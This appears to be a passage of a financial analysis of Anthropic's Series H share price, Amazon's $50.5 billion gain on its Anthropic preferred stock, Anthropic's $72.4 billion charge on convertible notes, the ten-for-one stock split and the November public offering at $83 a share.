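Amazon's preferred stock in Anthropic had no market price before the listing, so Amazon carried it at cost and changed the value when a transaction in similar shares, such as Series H, revealed a new price. In its second-quarter filing, which AllMind quotes, Amazon recorded upward adjustments of about $50.5 billion "to reflect observable changes in price related to Anthropic's fundings".

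The higher share price could explain most of this gain. Amazon held $32.0 billion of preferred stock at the end of March and bought another $5 billion of Series G shares in April. If all of this stock was valued at $259.14 a share, repricing it at $589.01 adds about $47 billion. A small number of additional shares from converted notes might explain the other $3 billion or so.

The gain Amazon recorded on its Anthropic stock was nearly twice the $27.5 billion it earned from its operations in the quarter. Neither company received cash from the adjustment.

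Amazon's figure is good evidence of the Series H share price because it comes from a regulatory filing and nearly matches a calculation from Forge's data. It adds very little evidence of what Anthropic was worth, because Amazon applied the new investors' price to shares it already owned rather than valuing the business independently.

### Anthropic's $72.4 billion charge

The same rise in the share price produced most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026, because the company had to record the resulting increase in the value of its convertible notes as a loss.

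Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026), based on a draft of the prospectus, and Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) both attribute the charge to the notes alone. EconoTimes' list, taken from the S-1, also includes derivative liabilities and SAFEs. A SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) is a contract in which an investor pays now and receives shares at a later round. A derivative liability could be another investor's right to buy stock at an old price.

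There are enough cheap Series H shares to explain most of the charge. If the notes that converted into them were worth $259.14 a share at the start of the year and $589.01 in June, Anthropic's debt on 163 million shares would have grown by $54 billion. If Anthropic was still valuing the notes at the Series F price of $140.97 in December, the increase would be $73 billion, almost exactly the reported charge. The lower figure is probably closer, because investors were already discussing a $350 billion valuation by early January. Derivative liabilities, SAFEs and other notes could account for the rest of the charge.

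Without the charge, the half-year loss would have been about $8.3 billion. The charge still reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company once the notes convert. They accepted that cost when Anthropic agreed to the conversion terms, and it grew as the share price rose.

Amazon's gain and Anthropic's loss come from different securities. Amazon's $50.5 billion gain was on preferred stock, and Anthropic records no loss when its preferred stock becomes more valuable. Anthropic's loss was mainly on notes. The passage that Calcbench quotes shows that Amazon left gains on its Anthropic notes out of net income until the notes converted. Amazon's reported profit at the end of June therefore still excluded some of the increase in value behind Anthropic's loss.

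### Series H and the public offering

In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. This price can't be compared directly with the earlier $589.01 because the company split its stock in between. Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial site, reports Anthropic's statement that it had split its Class A and Class N common stock ten for one on 17 September.

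The split did not directly cover preferred stock, but in such cases the conversion terms normally change so that each preferred share converts into ten common shares instead of one. Series H investors therefore paid the equivalent of $58.90 per common share, and the offering price was 41% higher. In less than six months, a lead investor's $2 billion had grown to about $2.8 billion.

The valuation that AP reported confirms the ten-for-one split, which turned the 1.638 billion shares from May into 16.38 billion. Anthropic then issued 1.10 billion new shares in the public offering and sold another 313 million privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Micron, at the same price of $83 a share. At that price, the total of 17.8 billion shares would be worth $1.48 trillion. Without the split, $83 a share would have valued the company at less than $140 billion before the new money.

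The rise from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion, about 55%, overstates the gain per share because it includes about $118 billion that Anthropic raised by selling new stock. Headlines had overstated the gain in May for the same reason. The shares that existed before the offering were worth $1.36 trillion, 41% more than $965 billion.

Anthropic responded to strong demand in November by raising both the size of the offering and the price, whereas in May it had enlarged the round and kept the price. On 17 November it was planning to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to its amended filing. It ended up selling 980 million at $83, plus 147 million more that the banks had an option to buy.

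The share price rose 41%, about as fast as quarterly revenue, which Mowshowitz puts 45% higher in the third quarter. Investors in November were therefore paying roughly the same price for each dollar of sales as the buyers of Series H, so the gain does not necessarily mean that Anthropic had sold Series H too cheaply.
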